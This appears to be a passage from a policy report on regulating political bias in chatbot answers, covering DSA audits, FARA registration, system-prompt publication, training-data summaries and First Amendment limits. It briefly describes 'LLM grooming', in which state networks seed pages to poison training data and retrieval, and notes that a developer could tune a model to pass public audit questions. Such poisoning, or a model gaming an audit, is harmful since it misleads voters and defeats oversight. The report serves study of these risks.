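The DSA may also help auditors who need answers from a withdrawn version of a chatbot. Companies must keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years, so if OpenAI had tested the earlier version, the results would still exist. The law firm Slaughter and May expects assessments to be harder for AI companies because their systems change so quickly. Between annual assessments, companies must do a new one only for new functions that are likely to have a critical impact, and it is uncertain whether a routine model update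 would count.

Since the bias in this example comes from the choice of pages, OpenAI could make ChatGPT retrieve pages from both sides before it answers, or pay for access to newspapers it cannot currently read. OpenAI would have to repeat the test after any change, just as Temu has promised to use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

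OpenAI could also have ChatGPT refuse to discuss the election and send people to the electoral authority's website. That would remove the measured bias but leave voters with less information. Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, so a blanket refusal could be hard to defend.

Neither article specifies how large a support bias is acceptable. OpenAI would have to set a limit and justify it, and the Commission could disagree. Verfassungsblog notes that the Commission is both a political body and the sole enforcer of these duties, and suggests considering independent oversight. This concern is stronger for election answers than for baby toys, because the Commission might have a view on the treaty.

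Enforcement would also come too late for the election. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024, fined the company 19 months later and accepted Temu's plan for improvements in October 2026. If it moved at the same speed against OpenAI, it would approve changes to ChatGPT about two years after the new parliament began sitting.

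## 2026: proposals for governing the pattern of outputs, and the objections to them

Users who suspect that a chatbot has influenced them can do little about it in court. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and AWO. In one scenario, an AI companion gradually reinforces a political ideology until its user's views become more intolerant. The analysts struggled to find any effective route to redress in the UK. The user would have to notice the influence, obtain evidence of how the assistant had operated, and often show that the developer fell short of a still poorly defined standard of care. Smakman wants policymakers to monitor the aggregate effects of such assistants.

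Six measures could help with those aggregate effects. Two are inferences from the evidence on FARA, and governments or officials have adopted or urged versions of the other four.

| Measure | Route of influence it reaches | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a source's legal disclosure into the answer | Retrieval | An inference from the FARA cases |
| Registering campaigns aimed at AI outputs | Training data and retrieval | An inference from the FARA cases |
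| Publishing system prompts and their changes | System prompts, including those behind editing tools | Voluntary at some companies; US agencies can request prompts when they buy models |
| Repeated output audits by outsiders | All four routes | Partly available under the DSA |
| Summaries of training data | Training data | Law in the EU and California |
| Joint detection of LLM grooming | Training data and retrieval | An EU official urged it in April 2026 |

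### Labels and registration

A law could require a chatbot that cites a page to repeat any disclosure the page must carry. Perplexity's answer about military cooperation would then have included, beside the link to Allyvia, a notice that the site's publisher works for Israel. Chatbots often retrieve only the passages that match a question, so publishers would need to put the disclosure in a fixed place that software checks. Developers could also check the sites their chatbots cite against the Department of Justice's public filings.

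This duty would not cover arguments that a model learned in training, because there is no page to check. It would also be awkward to apply when an answer combines six pages and only one has a label. The effect on honest publishers could be worse. If readers discount labelled sources, as the experiment with warnings of political bias suggests they might, foreign governments' agents have another reason not to register, and unlabelled propaganda may look independent by comparison.

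FARA filings now show a plan to influence chatbots only if a contract happens to mention it. The registration form could include questions about whether an agent intends to change AI outputs, on which subjects and through which websites. Researchers could then remove those websites from a chatbot's search results and measure how its answers change.

Covert operators would not register. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, of which 65% remain unattributed. In a sample of about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often, only 9.5% were official or state-controlled. Extending registration to domestic campaigns would create a different problem, because charities and newspapers also write pages they hope chatbots will use.

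### Publishing system prompts

Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace part of Grok's bias to one guideline because X had published its instructions. A general duty to publish system prompts would let researchers repeat the experiment on other products, including "Improve my post" buttons. The duty would have to cover every version, with its date, including the versions used in chats with web search on, which Anthropic does not publish.

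US federal agencies can already request this material from vendors. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on buying AI models, suggests that agencies with greater needs ask for system prompts, particularly any guidance on handling contradictory information. A vendor that adapts another company's model may also have to disclose the prompts, filters and further training it added. But vendors give this information to the agency, so requiring them to inform the public would go considerably further.

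A published prompt may not look suspicious. Nobody could have confidently predicted from the wording of X's guideline that it would add to Grok's bias on abortion, so researchers would also need a way to run the model without it. A company that wanted to hide a slant could instead train it into the model, and a duty to publish instructions would not reveal it.

### Repeated audits by outsiders

An output audit can detect a slant whatever its cause, because it measures the answers. In its memo, the Office of Management and Budget mentions suitable tests, such as paired prompts on political topics and comparisons between languages, but asks for the results of the vendor's own tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Zhang (2024), a sceptic of regulation, rejects licensing and content bans for chatbots in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational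 Competition* but favours well-designed audits.

Outside auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot before and after each major update and keep the answers, which would then still be available after a version was withdrawn. They should publish their method and most of their questions so that others can check the work, but keep some questions secret. Otherwise a developer could tune its model to pass the test.

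Testing many topics produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares 200 topics after an update, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each. Even if nothing has changed, about ten topics will appear to have shifted. Testing those ten again with fresh answers would leave half a false alarm on average, but requiring a second test also means missing more real changes. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, only 64% of such shifts will pass both.

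At about 1,560 answers per topic, the first round needs 312,000 answers from each version, which is manageable for a funded programme. Testing what people see is harder, because a chatbot may use memories of earlier conversations and may behave differently from the same model in the developer's interface for programmers. Auditors could recruit volunteers to ask some of the questions from their own accounts, though the volunteers would have to agree to share the answers they receive.

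### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013 imposes a similar duty. Developers must describe the general sources of their data, give its approximate size, and say whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

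A summary at this level might show that a model was trained on news websites, but not that the upstream country's state agency supplied more articles about the dam than the downstream country's newspapers did. Even a complete list of websites would not show which sites carried copies of state media, and Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-coordinated text in a public dataset on sites other than the state media's own.

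Developers could search their own data for known state material and publish the share that matches. That would be much more useful than a list of sources, but would not show how much the model had learned from the material.

### Joint detection of LLM grooming

Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 15 April, in *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*, that EU official Chiara Zannini had called on AI developers to work together to identify LLM grooming. A month earlier, the EEAS had described the Pravda network, which it called Portal Kombat, as "suspected" of the practice.

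Cooperation could build on existing methods. The EEAS records its incidents in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. Developers could add what their crawlers find, such as thousands of near-identical pages appearing in a dozen languages within a week. A company that recognised the pattern could warn the others before they trained on the pages.

A shared list of suspect sites would also spread mistakes. The EEAS defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, so the list would include lawful publishers, and one wrong entry could remove a newspaper from every leading chatbot. Publishers would need notice and a way to appeal. The benefit is uncertain, since GDI's list kept suspect sites out of Claude's search results without clearly changing how often Claude's answers agreed with those sites' claims. Joint detection would miss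 the scripted Chinese newspaper articles, which are not known to have been written for chatbots.

### Measuring bias without a neutral answer

Critics can object that an audit has no correct baseline to compare the answers with. Nobody can say exactly how often a chatbot should open with the upstream country's case. An even split seems fair but could mislead readers if the evidence strongly favoured one country.

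An auditor can avoid part of this problem by comparing a chatbot with itself:

| Comparison | What a difference could indicate | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in the languages of the two countries | Each country's media has shaped the answers in its own language | Readers in the two countries need different background |
| The old version and the new one | The update moved the slant | The new version knows about a recent drought |
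| With and without one instruction | The instruction causes part of the slant | The instruction makes the answers more accurate |

A regulator could require the developer to explain a large difference without dictating which answer the chatbot should give. This aim is more modest than neutrality, but it suits the available evidence. In the Grok experiment, for example, researchers could measure the guideline's effect without deciding how an ideal chatbot would discuss abortion.

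Self-comparison has a serious gap, because a model with the same slant in every language, version and setting would pass. Asking paired questions from opposite sides can reveal some of these cases, but only where it is reasonable to treat the two sides similarly, as with a treaty vote but not a dispute over whether a massacre took place.

### Governments that define neutrality for themselves

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, illustrates the risk of giving officials this task. It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The neutrality principle gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of an ideological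 dogma, and the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI.

Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice. A cautious vendor might train its model to say less about racial discrimination, which would also be a slant. The order therefore shows how a government can use the word "neutrality" while singling out its opponents' ideas.

The order applies only to federal purchases, and its opening section calls for caution about regulating models sold on the private market. It also directs the budget office to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts or evaluations. The office's memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Even so, agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach, and the order makes the vendor pay the decommissioning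 costs. A company that prefers one model for all its customers may therefore change everyone's answers to keep its federal contracts.

The memo also lets agencies ask what a vendor has changed to comply with another government's regulations. If OpenAI rebalanced ChatGPT's election answers to satisfy the European Commission, an American agency could ask the company to describe the change.

China's rules extend to the whole market. Zhang quotes Article 4 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image. The state thus supplies Chinese officials with the baseline that is otherwise missing. An output audit under these rules, even a technically excellent one, would measure conformity with the government's views.

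The best protection is to separate the power to measure answers from the power to prescribe them. A law could give independent researchers access and require publication of their results, while leaving the developer free to keep its answers unchanged. Some political pressure would remain, because whoever chooses the topics can decide which slants attract attention. In the United States, the Constitution also limits both powers.

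### *Moody* and the mix of viewpoints

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law prohibited platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained why Texas probably could not enforce its law against the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

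The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. According to the official summary of the case, Texas wanted to "correct the mix of viewpoints" on the platforms, and the First Amendment does not let a state interfere with private speech to pursue its own idea of ideological balance. AEI notes that Justice Samuel Alito called the majority's discussion of the Texas law nonbinding, but AEI reads that discussion as a clear signal from at least five justices.

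A law requiring ChatGPT to open half its answers about the dam with one country's case and half with the other's would have the same aim as the Texas law. OpenAI could also argue that choosing web pages for an answer is like choosing posts for a feed. The Court, in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, described selecting and organising other people's speech as "expressive activity of its own".

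*Moody* concerned social media platforms, however, and a court would have to decide how far its reasoning applies to chatbots. Facebook and YouTube wrote policies on the content they disfavoured and designed algorithms to apply them. OpenAI made no such choice about a slant that began with newspaper paywalls, so a state could argue that correcting it would not change anything OpenAI meant to express. OpenAI could answer that a government rule about which argument comes first controls its speech, whatever caused the original sequence.

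### Limits on compulsory disclosure

A state that only wants information must still justify forcing a company to provide it. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that American courts use three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the test that California's deepfake law AB 2839 failed. Laws rarely survive it.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
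- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they relate reasonably to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden.

The outcome of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) depended on which test the court applied. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and on how many posts they had flagged in each. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

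California called this a transparency measure, and the trial court applied *Zauderer*. The appeals court reasoned that a company reveals its opinion on a political controversy when it says whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation. The court did not consider that commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules would probably fail. It ordered a preliminary injunction against them.

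The court suggested narrower options without promising that they would be constitutional. For example, a company could disclose whether it moderates a category without defining that category, or provide a sample of the posts it removed without explaining why. The court also left open whether California could require reports containing the plain text of a company's terms of service.

The ruling makes some of the six measures easier to defend than others. A system prompt is an existing text, like terms of service, so publishing it would not require the company to form a new opinion. Outside auditors could test a chatbot without the developer having to make a statement. But a developer required to report whether answers are "politically biased" would have to make the kind of judgment that troubled the court. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to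 report on risks to children, because the law made them give opinions about harmful content. An American version of the DSA's risk assessments would probably face the same objection.

The current test case is AB 2013, the law on training data, which xAI sued to block. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*. He also warned that there was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Popular AI reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the decision, and that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

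xAI argued that California really wanted to root out bias in training data. Bernal rejected this because nothing in the law requires disclosures about bias. A law written openly to expose political slant would lose that defence, so legislators may do better to ask for facts about sources and instructions and leave the conclusions to researchers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of the disclosure law, argues that a few large companies control information about how their systems work and affect public debate. On this view, disclosure serves free speech by helping people make informed decisions as citizens.

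### Whether competition is enough

Zhang argues that regulators usually exaggerate the dangers of new media. From 1949, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present them in a balanced way. The main justification was that broadcast frequencies were scarce. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, after the number of stations and other sources had grown.

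Zhang applies the same reasoning to chatbots, which compete with each other and with search engines, newspapers and other sources. If one chatbot gives biased answers, people can use another or check elsewhere. Heavy regulation could weaken this protection, because large companies can afford to comply but new ones may not be able to. Zhang accepts that competition is less effective at protecting privacy and copyright, but expects it to reduce bias and misinformation.

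Some evidence supports this. In Drop Site's small test, some chatbots mentioned Paxpoint's connection to Israel but others did not. A user whose chatbot refuses to write political criticism can also try another one.

But competition depends on people noticing a difference. Nobody would leave a chatbot because it began 55% of its answers with electricity instead of 50%. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly leaned in the same direction when they edited posts, so someone who switched might get much the same slant. Competition could even make matters worse, because Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that a company that corrects distortions in its writing assistant may lose customers to one that doesn't.

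Newspapers and other outside sources are a better check on shared slants, if people still read them. Zhang also favours well-designed transparency and traceability, because they help people choose between sources. Published audits would also help people choose, and competition would be a better check on slants that customers could compare.

### US federal policy and bills

US federal policy barely addresses diffuse influence outside government purchasing. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI that, according to The Regulatory Review, recommends leaving AI to existing agencies rather than creating a new federal rulemaking body. The existing agencies that deal with influence include the Department of Justice, which enforces FARA, and the Federal Election Commission, whose rules apply only to advertisements or impersonation.

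Two bills in Congress deal with related problems. Senator Adam Schiff has reintroduced a bill against political deepfakes, which would not apply to accurate text. In the House, members of both parties are sponsoring the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Under this bill, the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on what developers must disclose about the sources of their training data, their training methods and any collection of users' data. Researchers could use that information to look for the source of a slant, but they would still have to measure the models' answers.

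The budget office's memo comes closest to a federal rule on the pattern of outputs, because it refers to tests for political bias. It covers only models that agencies buy, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.
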